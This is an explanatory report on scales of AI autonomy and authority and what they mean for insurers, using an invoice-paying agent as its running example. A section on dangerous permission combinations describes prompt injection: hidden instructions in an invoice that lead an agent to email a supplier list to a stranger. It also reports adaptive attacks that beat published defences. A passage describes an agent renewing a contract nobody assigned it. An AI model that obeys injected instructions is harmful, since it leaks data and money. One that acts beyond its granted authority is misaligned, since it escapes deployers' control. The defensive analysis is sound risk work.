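# Levels of AI autonomy, from drafting text to acting independently, and what they mean for risk and insurance

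## The scale in outline and the insurance terms needed to follow it

An AI system's autonomy is how far it operates without a person deciding or approving its steps. Some systems write text for someone to read, while others pay bills, delete files and sign contracts as people watch. Insurers care about the difference because an error in a draft usually costs nothing until a person acts on it, whereas a mistaken payment is a loss as soon as the money leaves the account.

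A company with a few hundred suppliers might use an AI system to handle incoming invoices. The company is the deployer, meaning the business that uses the system rather than the firm that built the underlying model. The company can hand over more or less of the job to the system.

| Step | What the system does with an invoice | What a person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Drafts | Compares the invoice with the order and writes a note that the price looks 4% too high | Reads the note and does everything else |
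| 2. Prepares an action for a person to carry out | Fills in the payment form with the amount and the supplier's bank details | Checks the form, logs in to the bank and sends the money |
| 3. Acts once a person approves | Proposes the payment, then sends it after approval | Approves or rejects each payment |
| 4. Acts alone within set limits | Pays invoices of up to $5,000 from known suppliers and passes on the rest | Sets the limits and handles whatever falls outside them |
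| 5. Acts independently | Pays any amount, adds suppliers, changes their bank details, agrees new prices | Watches a log and can stop the system |

Steps 2 and 3 look almost the same to the clerk, who sees every payment before the money moves. At step 2, however, only the clerk has the bank login and can send money, so the worst a faulty system can do is mislead the clerk. At step 3 the system can send money too, and the software rule that requires the clerk's approval may fail. From step 4 onwards, nobody checks ordinary payments beforehand.

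The $5,000 ceiling is part of the system's action authority, which is what the deployer permits it to do, such as pay, delete, send or sign, and up to what amount. A system with a $50 ceiling and one with a $5 million ceiling are both at step 4, so the step alone doesn't show how large a loss could be.

There is no standard scale of AI autonomy, and these five steps are a working composite of several published ones. *How Autonomous Is Your AI?*, an article from the advisory firm Datos Insights, adds a five-level framework for insurance. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) ranks systems partly by what they can affect, with robots and industrial controls at the top, so a closely supervised robot would rank above an unsupervised payment system.

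### What makes a system an agent

Zhu notes that lawyers, regulators and engineers have not agreed on a definition of agentic AI either. Under Zhu's four-part test, an agentic system pursues an objective through several steps of reasoning, calls on outside tools, keeps some memory of its progress, and makes lasting changes outside itself. The last part matters most to an insurer. A system that only produces information creates what Zhu calls information risk, because a person still has to rely on the output before anything goes wrong. A system that can change a bank balance or a database creates action risk, and can cause an insured loss by itself.

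Other writers distinguish agents by how little human supervision they have. *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) separates agents from tools by how far they act directly in the world towards distant goals, with little human intervention or instruction on how to reach them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for an AI insurance market, makes "limited or no human oversight" part of its definition and gives moving funds as an example of what agents do. By this standard, the invoice system probably becomes an agent only at step 4.

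A looser definition suits a scale better because the amount of oversight varies along it. Here, an AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and can use tools to change things outside the conversation. The invoice system clearly qualifies from step 3, and arguably from step 2 if a half-completed form at the bank counts as a change. At step 1 it is a writing aid, but "the invoice agent" is a convenient name for it at every step.

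Some similar software falls outside the definition. A program that pays the same rent on the first of every month moves money without approval and can send it to the wrong account, but it follows a fixed rule and may not count as AI. A model that scores job applicants is AI, but Zhu would not call it agentic unless it starts, authorises or controls what happens next.

### How business insurance works

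A business pays an insurer a premium, and in return the insurer promises to pay for certain losses during a set period, usually a year. The business bears the first part of each loss, called the deductible. The limit is the most the insurer will pay. Suppose the invoice agent, at step 5, sends $400,000 to a thief posing as a supplier, and the company's policy has a $50,000 deductible and a $250,000 limit above it. If the policy covers the loss, the company bears the first $50,000, the insurer pays the next $250,000, and the company bears the remaining $100,000.

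That is a first-party loss, one the policyholder suffers directly. Liability insurance pays when the policyholder owes money to someone else. If the invoice agent emails one supplier's confidential prices to a competitor, the injured supplier may sue, and the company would claim its defence costs and any damages under a liability policy. Demand for liability cover depends on what courts make businesses pay for. Weil and colleagues point out that American employers are already liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, and that courts could plausibly extend the doctrine to AI agents acting for their users.

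Businesses buy these protections in separate lines:

- Cyber insurance deals mainly with breaches and attacks on computer systems.
- Professional liability, also called errors and omissions, deals with negligent services to clients.
- General liability deals with injury and damage to outsiders.
- Crime insurance deals with theft and fraud.
- Directors' and officers' insurance deals with claims against a company's managers.

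Each line of insurance has its own trigger, the kind of event that must occur before the insurer pays. If the invoice agent misreads a decimal point and pays ten times the sum due, a cyber policy triggered by a security breach may not apply, because nobody has broken into anything. Triggers can also depend on who caused the damage. Insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their cyber wording, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026), and one question for the industry is whether an autonomous system fits the usual definition of an attacker.

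An exclusion is wording that removes a stated kind of loss from cover. Exclusions matter most in "all risks" policies, which cover every cause of loss they do not exclude, whereas "named perils" policies cover only the causes they list. In *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), the New Jersey Appellate Division restated the general rule on burden of proof, which is that the policyholder must show that a claim falls within the basic terms of the policy, and the insurer must then prove that an exclusion applies. A gap in the wording therefore tends to favour the policyholder under an all-risks policy and the insurer under a policy with a narrow trigger.

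Insurers buy reinsurance, which passes part of their losses to another company, the reinsurer. This lets them sell policies with higher limits than their own capital could safely support. A reinsurer that backs many insurers is exposed to accumulation risk, the chance that one cause produces losses for many policyholders at once.

### Silent and affirmative cover

Affirmative cover names a kind of loss expressly. Cover is silent when the policy neither mentions nor excludes the loss, so that the general wording may or may not reach it. Insurers learned to worry about silence from cyberattacks. Covington's *The noise about silent cyber insurance coverage* (2020) uses "silent cyber" for cover that a policyholder may find for cyber losses in traditional property and liability policies. (Covington, a law firm, later argued the policyholder's side in the Merck appeal.)

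The term became famous through a cyberattack that began on 27 June 2017. Attackers had hidden malware, later named NotPetya, in updates to a Ukrainian accounting program. Merck, an American pharmaceutical company, used the program to send tax and invoice data to the Ukrainian government. NotPetya reached about 10,000 of Merck's machines within ninety seconds and eventually over 40,000. The malware spread to at least 64 countries. Bateman (2020), in *War, Terrorism, and Catastrophe in Cyber Insurance*, attributes the attack to Russian military intelligence and puts the worldwide loss at about $10 billion, of which about $3 billion was insured.

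Much of that $3 billion came from policies not sold as cyber insurance. Merck had affirmative cyber cover, but its limits were low, so it turned to its property policies. These had $1.75 billion in total limits above a $150 million deductible, spread over 26 policies in three layers. Reinsurance News reported an estimate by PCS, a loss-estimating service, that Merck's insured loss came to $250 million of affirmative cover and $1.75 billion of silent cover. The silent portion equals the entire limit of the property policies, which suggests that PCS assumed the insurers would pay in full. Artemis reported small losses under errors-and-omissions policies and even kidnap-and-ransom policies, though most of the total came from business interruption under property policies.

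Merck is the standard example of silent cyber, although its policies addressed cyber damage more explicitly than that label implies. Bateman describes them as neither covering nor excluding cyber risks, but the court record shows that they counted the "destruction, distortion or corruption" of computer data as physical damage, and that another clause covered interruption after a malicious act against the company's computers. The insurers disputed the claim on other grounds, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. A lower court ruled against them on summary judgment, without a trial, in December 2021, and the appeal court upheld that ruling in May 2023. The lower court reasoned that the insurers had known about cyberattacks, some of them by states, and had left the old war wording unchanged.

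By the time of the appeal, eight insurers were still contesting about $699 million. The state supreme court agreed to hear the case, but the parties settled on confidential terms before it ruled, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). The settlement came six and a half years after the attack. Unclear wording can leave buyers in long disputes like this one and, in Bateman's account, exposes insurers to losses for which they never collected a premium.

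Regulators acted before the courts did. In January 2019 Britain's insurance regulator told insurers to plan how they would reduce unintended cyber exposure. That July Lloyd's (2019), the London insurance market, issued a bulletin ordering its underwriters to affirm or exclude cyber cover in every policy, starting with property policies from January 2020. The bulletin's definition of cyber risk included accidents and lost data as well as attacks. The last phase ended in July 2021, according to a presentation by Lloyd's (2022).

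AI losses are now in a similar position. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "silent-AI exposure" to mean AI-related losses that fall under policies whose drafters did not clearly have AI in mind. They think the questions are harder than with silent cyber, because AI may be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used to cause it, the product that failed, or only part of the background. For example, a clerk who approves a false invoice on the invoice agent's advice has made a human error with AI in the background, but at step 5 no clerk is involved in the same payment.

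Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover as of March 2026. The lead author works for an AI insurer, and such firms gain when buyers doubt their older policies, so the exact figure deserves some caution. The broader claim that most of this cover is silent is less doubtful, since The Star's *Who covers AI business blunders?* (2026) also says insurers have so far covered AI liability largely by implication. That is starting to change. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are moving to affirmative wording, while American insurers are concentrating on exclusions.

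### When private insurers can carry a risk

Clear wording does not make a risk insurable. Insurability is how well a risk meets the conditions under which private insurers can price and carry it, and the classic list comes from Berliner (1982), who gave eight criteria. Leung and colleagues condense them to six:

1. Losses happen by chance.
2. The insurer can assess how likely losses are and how large they will be.
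3. Losses are independent of one another.
4. The largest possible loss has a bound.
5. The premium is one that the buyer will pay and the insurer can live on.
6. Nobody causes the loss on purpose, and cover does not encourage carelessness.

Pooling depends on losses being independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, and each company's yearly loss varies around its average with a standard deviation of $100,000. If the losses are independent, the average loss per company has a standard deviation of only $1,000 ($100,000 divided by the square root of 10,000), and the insurer can set a premium with some confidence. If the losses of every pair of companies instead have a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation of the average rises to about $10,000, and selling more policies barely reduces it. NotPetya was a correlated shock. AI agents could produce another, since three model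 providers supply over 80% of deployments by Trout and colleagues' count.

The sixth condition refers to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care because someone else will pay. For example, a company insured against mistaken payments might raise its invoice agent's ceiling from $5,000 to $50,000 and stop reading the log. Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest customers to buy the most insurance when the insurer cannot tell them apart from the rest and charges everyone the same. Berliner's list had a separate criterion for such differences between what the customer and the insurer know. The six conditions do not list it separately, but an insurer still faces the problem when it cannot see how much authority a customer has given its agents.

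In Insurance Thought Leadership's *AI Reshapes Landscape of Insurance Coverage*, a technology chief and an insurance consultant at Tata Consultancy Services argue that, as autonomy increases, existing lines of insurance address "only fragments of AI-driven loss". The claim to test is that insurance covers a smaller share of losses as autonomy rises, so that a company whose invoice agent works at step 5 would recover proportionally less than one whose agent works at step 1.

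## How scales rank systems by the person's role

Testing that claim requires a way to judge how autonomous a system is. Most published scales rank systems by the person's role, based on whether someone still chooses the action, approves it, or only hears about it afterwards. The scales are roughly similar at the two ends but differ in the middle, and the same invoice agent can rank near the bottom of one scale and near the top of another.

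### Ten levels for one decision

Writers usually credit the idea of levels to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), whose report *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* dealt with remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. A fully autonomous underwater robot was beyond the technology of the day. Levels of automation were a way to get some of the benefit without one, according to Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, a critique of the whole idea. Most people now quote a condensed list, which runs roughly as follows:

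1. The person does everything.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows them to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
7. The computer acts, and must then tell the person.
8. The computer acts, and tells the person only on request.
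9. The computer acts, and determines for itself whether to tell the person.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

At step 1, an invoice agent could be anywhere from level 2 to level 4, depending on whether it lists every possible response to a doubtful invoice or recommends one. Level 5 corresponds to step 3. Level 6 has no exact counterpart among the five steps. An agent at that level might hold each payment for two hours so that the clerk can cancel it. The clerk has a chance to review every payment, as at step 3, but if the clerk doesn't respond, the agent sends the payment instead of waiting for approval.

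Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the clerk learns afterwards, which affects how long an error lasts. If the agent has to report each payment, the clerk may notice after the first transfer that the money went to a thief's bank account. If it reports only on request, the payments to the thief may continue for a month.

The list has no level for an agent that acts alone up to $5,000, because each level describes a single decision. Johnson and colleagues point out that the original three-page table covered only "a single elemental decisive step". The invoice agent at step 4 is at level 7 or above for a $3,000 payment but below level 5 for a $9,000 payment, because it hands the larger invoice to a person. Researchers applied the levels to whole systems anyway, and Sheridan later wrote that people had taken them more seriously than expected.

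*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gave designers a way to decide which functions to automate, and how far. It separated four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A system can be highly automated in one and barely automated in another. For instance, the invoice agent gathers and analyses the information and the clerk decides at both steps 2 and 3, which differ only in who acts.

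Separating the functions also makes it easier to see how an agent can have a lot of influence at a low level of autonomy. Johnson and colleagues ask who holds the power when a machine filters the options and the person has no other way to learn what they were. Suppose the invoice agent recommends paying a printer $12,400 but doesn't mention that the printer's bank details changed yesterday. The clerk makes the decision, but on information the agent selected. For this reason among others, Johnson and colleagues doubt that the levels form a true order. They would describe autonomy along several dimensions specific to the task. They also think the four functions, though an improvement, leave out how the person's work and the machine's depend on each other.

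Researchers still use Sheridan and Verplank's old scale despite the criticism. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026), for example, matches five new levels to ranges on that scale.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) moves from single decisions to whole tasks. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and names each level after the role left for the user.

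| Level and user's role | Who plans | Who acts | When the agent consults the user | What control the user keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Operator | User | User, with help from the agent on request | Before any action the user did not request | Full control of the work |
| 2. Collaborator | Both | Both, often in parallel | Frequently | Can edit the agent's work or take it over at any point |
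| 3. Consultant | Agent, with the user's comments | Mostly the agent | When it needs expertise or preferences | Can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4. Approver | Agent | Agent | When it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential | Can approve or reject, and set conditions for approval beforehand |
| 5. Observer | Agent | Agent | Never | A log to read and an emergency off switch |

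Feng and colleagues show how the five levels differ by following one request through all of them, with the same model, tools and computer each time. The user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

At Level 1 the user decides to search the web first and look at datasets later. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports when the user clicks a button, and completes lines of code. At Level 2 the agent drafts a plan. The user edits it to assign the reading to the agent and keep the data analysis. When the agent can't get past a paywall, it notifies the user, who decides to skip the article.

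At Level 3 the agent takes the lead. It still shows the user its plan, and if the user wants to postpone the quantitative work, it writes a new plan. The user can comment on the draft report but may not be able to rewrite it. At Level 4 the agent shows the plan only for the user's information. It chooses its own datasets and skips most articles it can't open, but still asks the user for a password. It also chooses a format for the report, such as bullet points, and asks the user to approve it, whereas a Level 3 agent might ask what sort of report the user wants. At Level 5 the user submits the request and receives a finished report.

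Feng and colleagues also classify real products as they stood in June 2025. They place Microsoft Copilot at Level 1, OpenAI's Operator at Level 2 (where the user is a collaborator), Google's Gemini Deep Research at Level 3, and the coding agent Devin at Level 4. Their two examples at Level 5, Voyager and The AI Scientist, are research systems.

Their main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, or let an agent that only does arithmetic run unsupervised in the background all day. Johnson and colleagues had made a similar distinction between self-sufficiency, which is getting a job done without help, and self-directedness, which is freedom from outside control.

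The invoice agent could use the same model at all five steps, and the company could move it from step 3 to step 4 by changing a setting, so an insurer can't work out the level of autonomy from the model's name. In practice, though, autonomy and capability probably rise together, since a business is more likely to stop requiring approvals after the agent has been right for several months.

Feng and colleagues' proposed test of autonomy also makes an agent's level depend on its capability. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no user. If the agent misses a chosen success rate, the evaluator gives it increasing help until it reaches that rate, and the amount of help determines the level. Suppose the pass mark is 95% and the invoice agent handles only 90% of test invoices correctly by itself. It would not qualify as Level 5, yet a company could still run it with no one involved.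 An insurer would have more reason to worry about that agent than about one that passed.

### The same invoice agent on different scales

Reavis (2026), in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, proposed a scale for businesses deciding what controls an agent needs. Jim Reavis heads the Cloud Security Alliance, a computer security organisation, and offered the scale as a starting point for discussion. It has six levels, numbered from zero like the driving automation levels that inspired it:

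- Level 0: the AI provides information, and people perform every action.
- Level 1: the AI acts, but a person approves each action first.
- Level 2: a person approves a plan or a batch, and the AI carries it out.
- Level 3: the AI acts alone within boundaries, such as approving expenses up to $1,000, and refers anything else to a person.
- Level 4: the AI acts alone across a broad range of work while people watch for anomalies.
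- Level 5: the AI sets its own goals and may change its own behaviour.

Reavis does not think any business should use Level 5 today.

Morris and colleagues' "Levels of AGI", a paper mainly about how general and capable AI systems are, includes a scale based on the AI's role. Lassiter and Bent (2026) summarise its five levels in *Defining AI Agents*. The AI is first a tool for small parts of a task, then a consultant that a person calls on, an equal collaborator, an expert that leads while a person guides it, and finally a fully autonomous agent. The names are easy to confuse with Feng's, because the consultant at level 2 of this scale is the AI, while the consultant at level 3 of Feng's is a person who gives advice after the AI has taken over most of the work.

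Morris and colleagues link higher autonomy to progress in capability, while Feng and colleagues want to keep the two separate. Morris and colleagues also give each level its own risks, such as loss of writing skills at level 1 and mass job displacement at level 4, but few of these risks would lead to an insurance claim.

Lassiter and Bent also describe a four-level scale from the OECD. At no-action autonomy, the system only recommends. At low-action autonomy, it acts if a person approves, and at medium-action autonomy, it acts unless a person stops it. At high-action autonomy, it acts without human involvement.

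Nobody designed these scales to fit together, so matching them to the five steps takes some judgement.

| The five steps | Sheridan and Verplank (1–10) | OECD (four levels) | Feng and colleagues (1–5) | Cloud Security Alliance, Reavis (0–5) | Morris and colleagues (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Drafts | 2–4 | No-action | 1 | 0 | 1–2 |
| 2. Prepares an action for a person to carry out | 4 | No-action | 1–3, depending on who plans | 0 | 1–3 |
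| 3. Acts once a person approves | 5 | Low-action | 1 if the person plans, 4 if the agent does | 1, or 2 for batches | 3–4 |
| 4. Acts alone within set limits | 7–9 inside the limits, below 5 outside them | Medium-action inside the limits | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5. Acts independently | 7–9 | Medium-action, or high-action if nobody is watching | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The scales disagree most in the row for step 3. A system that needs approval for every action is halfway up Sheridan and Verplank's list, second of four levels on the OECD's scale and one level above the bottom on Reavis's. Feng's scale, however, puts the approver role at Level 4 of 5.

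Part of this is only a difference in wording. In Feng and colleagues' scale, a person in the approver role signs off on a few actions, and the agent takes the rest alone. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses Feng's levels to sort companies' agents by risk, likewise describes Level 4 as one where the agent needs approval only in specified risk scenarios. An agent that has to consult its user before every action has low autonomy in Feng's scale too.

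There is still a real difference between the two scales. Suppose the invoice agent reads the post, resolves mismatches with suppliers and decides what to pay first without the clerk. It requests approval only to send money, the one consequential action in the job. By Feng's description, it is at Level 4. If the clerk instead picks out each invoice, tells the agent to check it and prepare the payment, and then approves the payment, the clerk is planning the work and the agent is at Level 1. Both arrangements are step 3 because a person approves every payment before it is sent.

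Feng's levels describe who runs the whole task, while the five steps describe who releases the action that could cause a loss. An insurer covering mistaken payments would care more about who releases the payment. Who plans the task still affects risk somewhat, because a clerk who picked out the invoice has probably examined it more closely than one who sees only an approval button.

Batch approval is also hard to place. If the clerk approves Friday's list of 80 invoices averaging $3,000, one click releases $240,000. Reavis gives batch approval its own level. Among the five steps, it belongs at step 3 if the agent must pay exactly what is on the list, and closer to step 4 if the agent can change the list as it goes.

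"Fully autonomous" also means different things on different scales. Feng's Level 5 agent still works on a request from its user and has an off switch. Reavis's can choose its own goals, and a computer at Sheridan and Verplank's level 10 ignores people altogether. Both go beyond anything in the five steps. A statement such as "Level 5 agents are uninsurable" would be hard to assess without knowing which scale it refers to.

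Some scales combine the person's role with other factors. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues propose levels that rise as the user contributes less and the developers write less of the code. One can happen without the other. An agent might write its own program for matching invoices but still wait for a clerk before each payment. It would rank high if judged by who writes the code and low if judged by the user's role.

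Converting one scale into another is difficult even for people who helped build them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents. To be included, an agent had to reach at least the third of five levels on a scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, at which a system does most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical decisions. The index equated this with Feng's Level 2, where the user and the agent share the planning and the work. The description seems closer to Feng's Level 3, where the agent does most of the work and consults the user.

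### Switching modes and agents that approve agents

A single product can operate at several levels in one morning. Suppose the invoice agent has an approval mode and an automatic mode with no payment limit. The clerk approves payments one at a time, then sees a hundred small invoices still waiting and switches to automatic mode for the rest of the session.

Sheridan and Verplank's list fits this case easily because it applies to each decision separately. The payments are at level 5 before the switch and at level 7 or above after it. Scales that rate whole systems need an extra rule. Reavis leaves open whether a system should have one level or several, and suggests that an agent might also move down automatically, from Level 3 to Level 1, when something looks abnormal. Feng and colleagues define autonomy by how a system is designed, but here the developer designed the product for both modes.

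Staufer and colleagues had a similar problem with platforms on which customers build their own agents, so they assessed the most capable version that a customer could readily set up. Applying their rule to modes would put the invoice agent at step 5 even if the clerk never used the automatic setting.

That is hard on careful users, but an average would be worse. Suppose the clerk approves 1,900 payments in a month and the agent automatically sends another 100 that nobody sees beforehand. The average would be step 3.1, which doesn't describe anything the company does. The steps are also only ranks, so averaging them means little.

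It would be more useful to record the highest mode the clerk can turn on without permission, since that mode determines what could go wrong. After a loss, the log should show which mode was on when the payment went out. Johnson and colleagues make the underlying point that autonomy is a relationship between a machine and a task in a given situation, not a fixed property of the machine.

Teams of agents pose a different problem for these scales. Suppose the company replaces the clerk with a second AI agent. The payment agent proposes each payment, the reviewing agent approves or rejects it, and a manager reads a report on Mondays. Level 1 on Reavis's scale and level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's both require a human's approval. The reviewing agent's approval therefore does not count on either scale, and the two agents are acting as a pair without human approval.

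Feng's scale gives a less definite answer. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines a user as "an entity, human or AI, who issues an initial request", so a chatbot that calls on a specialised medical agent is that agent's user. If the reviewing agent assigned the work, it is the payment agent's user, and the payment agent could be at Level 1 in relation to it. The pair could still be at Level 5 in relation to the manager. If the reviewing agent only checks work that someone else requested, it isn't a user.

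This definition makes sense for engineers. Feng and colleagues want to predict which agents will work well together. They expect trouble from a team made up entirely of Level 1 agents, each waiting for instructions, or entirely of Level 5 agents, which might communicate too little for anyone to steer them. (They also propose certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate.) But under this definition, an agent considered by itself can look closely supervised even if no person has any part in the work.

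An insurance assessment works better if it covers everything that happens between the supplier's invoice and the company's bank account, and checks whether a person takes part anywhere in that process. On the five-step scale, the two agents are at step 4 if the company limits what they can pay and at step 5 if it does not, and adding a third agent to approve the second would not change that.

The reviewing agent may still prevent losses. Suppose the payment agent accepts 1 in 100 fraudulent invoices and the reviewing agent misses 1 in 10. If their errors are independent, 1 fraudulent invoice in 1,000 gets through. But if both agents are built on the same model, the same forged letterhead may well get past both, and the rate would stay close to 1 in 100.

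## Why authority to act must be measured separately

Supervision by a clerk or a second agent affects how often a bad payment gets through, but not how large it is. A forged invoice that fools everyone might be for $40 or $4 million. A second family of classifications is therefore based on what a system can change.

### Zhu's five classes

Zhu divides AI systems into five classes for insurers. The right-hand column below adds a rough match to the five steps.

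| Zhu's class | What the systems do | Closest of the five steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assistive systems | Chatbots and coding assistants produce text, advice or code, and cannot act beyond the conversation | 1 |
| Tool-enabled copilots | Look things up in other software or prepare actions, while people approve the important decisions | 2–3 |
| Autonomous digital agents | Browse websites, make transactions, change files, write to outsiders | 4–5 |
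| Multi-agent systems | Several specialised agents divide a job and delegate parts of it to one another | Any |
| Cyber-physical agents | Robots, vehicles, industrial controls, medical devices and building systems act on the physical world | Any |

Autonomy and authority rise together up to the class of autonomous digital agents. The next class, multi-agent systems, adds more agents, and the top class, cyber-physical agents, adds the ability to affect physical objects, but neither feature is a degree of autonomy. If the company adds an agent to review its payment agent's work, the pair moves up a class, even though the change is meant to catch more errors. A heating controller that can only vary an office between 19 and 22 degrees has very little authority, but it belongs in the top class because it has physical effects.

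Physical reach and the number of agents still matter to an insurer. Physical reach changes the kind of loss, and Zhu assigns injury and property damage to different policies from faulty digital services. The number of agents affects how errors spread. *Agent Security RFI*, a response to a government consultation, notes that one chatbot's answer reaches another only if a person copies it, whereas agents can pass material to each other directly, including to agents outside the user's control. Recording them as separate facts would be clearer than putting them at the top of an autonomy ladder.

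### Producing information and changing things

At step 3, the invoice agent crosses Zhu's boundary between information risk and action risk. That boundary comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) invited comments on agents that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". It left out most questions about ordinary chatbots.

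NIST used the phrase to keep the replies on topic, not as a formal definition. Its general description of an agent system is looser and covers at least one generative AI model plus software that gives the model tools for a range of discretionary actions. NIST treats a system with several sub-agents as a larger version of the same thing, which doesn't support ranking multi-agent systems higher.

Zhu's boundary is a crude measure of risk because it puts an agent that can rename files in a shared folder on the same side as one that can wire $5 million. It also omits the risk from reading data. An agent that opens the payroll file changes nothing, but if the salaries leak, the company can't undo the leak.

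### What authority consists of

A fuller description of authority starts with the kinds of action the deployer permits. Zhu's list includes making payments, writing to outsiders, changing live software, approving or refusing consequential decisions, handling sensitive data and controlling physical processes.

A list of actions can still be too broad. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security staff, describes an invoice agent that finds its company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but a renewal is a new contract, and nobody gave the agent the job of making contracts. A spending ceiling wouldn't prevent this because it restricts the amount, not the purpose.

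The next component is the money or data the agent can reach. A $5,000 ceiling on each payment does not cap the total loss. Suppose the agent can make 40 payments a day and must pause every Friday evening until a manager has reviewed the week's log. In five working days it could send 200 payments, totaling up to $1 million. OpenAI calls this the maximum completed effect, the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before it needs another independent decision. A daily limit of $20,000 would reduce it to $100,000, but the agent would still be at step 4.

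With data, the equivalent is how many records the agent can open and how sensitive they are. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Even if a person must approve each reply, the agent has already read the records and could leak them through another route it is allowed to use. The agent would be no higher than step 3 even if it could open every customer's file.

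Reversibility is how far the company can undo a completed action. If the invoice agent pays a regular supplier twice, the supplier will probably return the money or credit it to the next bill. If it pays a thief, the money may be gone by morning. The action and the amount are the same, so reversibility depends partly on who receives the money. It also depends on the agent's other permissions. A company can restore deleted records from last night's backup, unless the agent can delete backups too. NIST asked respondents how far companies had got with ways to undo agents' unwanted actions, so it evidently considered the question open.

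Outsiders can manipulate an agent through what it reads, and they may rely on what it sends them. A stranger can manipulate an agent that opens every email to the accounts department much more easily than one that reads only the company's own purchase orders. An error that might mislead three managers in an internal report could mislead thousands of customers on a public website.

### Permissions that are dangerous together

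Scoring these components one by one can miss risks that come from combining them. The best-known example involves prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system will read. An attacker might use white text on a white background to hide an instruction in an invoice for the agent to email the company's supplier list to a stranger. Language models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions in a document, so the agent may send the list.

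In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, identifies three properties that together let an attacker steal data this way: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found the weakness, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and Slack. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. They can't do the same for a customer who connects tools from several suppliers.

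Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from stealing data to taking actions. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of the following properties in any one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the company must have some other reliable way to check them.

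At step 4 the invoice agent has all three, because it reads suppliers' invoices, can access the company's accounts and sends money. The company could fix this by restricting the agent to invoices from senders it trusts, by running it on a test copy with no real accounts, or by having a clerk approve each payment. Only the clerk's approval would change the agent's place on the five steps. The other two changes would reduce its exposure or its authority without changing its autonomy.

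The rule has gaps. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed it because the trifecta covers only data theft, but he objected in a later addition that Meta's diagram showed the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change things as safe. For example, an agent that reads strangers' comments and can edit the company's public website could post something defamatory without seeing a confidential file. Meta also warns that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, or against a user who confirms a warning without reading it.

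Filters that try to catch malicious instructions are a poor substitute for removing a permission. Willison describes an October 2025 paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which 14 researchers attacked 12 published defences and adjusted their attacks as they went. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and human contestants defeated all 12.

Leung and colleagues reviewed the public materials for 26 insurance products and exclusions and found none that expressly covered or excluded the trifecta. They think companies should remove one of the three properties before they look for cover. They also think insurers should examine a customer's permissions when deciding whether to insure it and on what conditions. They base this on the requirement that losses happen by chance. An attack may be unpredictable, but it exploits a weakness in a configuration that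 the company chose.

### Autonomy plotted against authority

Treating autonomy and authority as separate measures gives four combinations.

| | Low authority | High authority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Low autonomy** | ChatGPT answering a lawyer's research questions. It writes text, and the lawyer decides how to use it. | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent at its launch in July 2025. It could act on websites, but had to get the user's confirmation for consequential actions. |
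| **High autonomy** | Voyager, a research agent that plays the video game Minecraft with nobody directing it. | Waymo's driverless taxis, which carry passengers through public traffic with nobody at the wheel. |

A single scale works well for systems on the diagonal from the lawyer's ChatGPT to the driverless taxi, but badly for Voyager and the ChatGPT agent. A scale based on the person's role ranks Voyager far above the ChatGPT agent, and Feng and colleagues put Voyager at their highest level. Yet Voyager can do little more harm than losing a game and running up a computing bill, while the ChatGPT agent could spend its user's money.

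This mismatch may be common in business. A sensible company would keep requiring approval for its largest payments but not for its smallest, so its most closely supervised agents would also handle the most money. Claims records might then show bigger losses at step 3 than at step 4, and an insurer that looked only at the step could wrongly conclude that approval increases losses.

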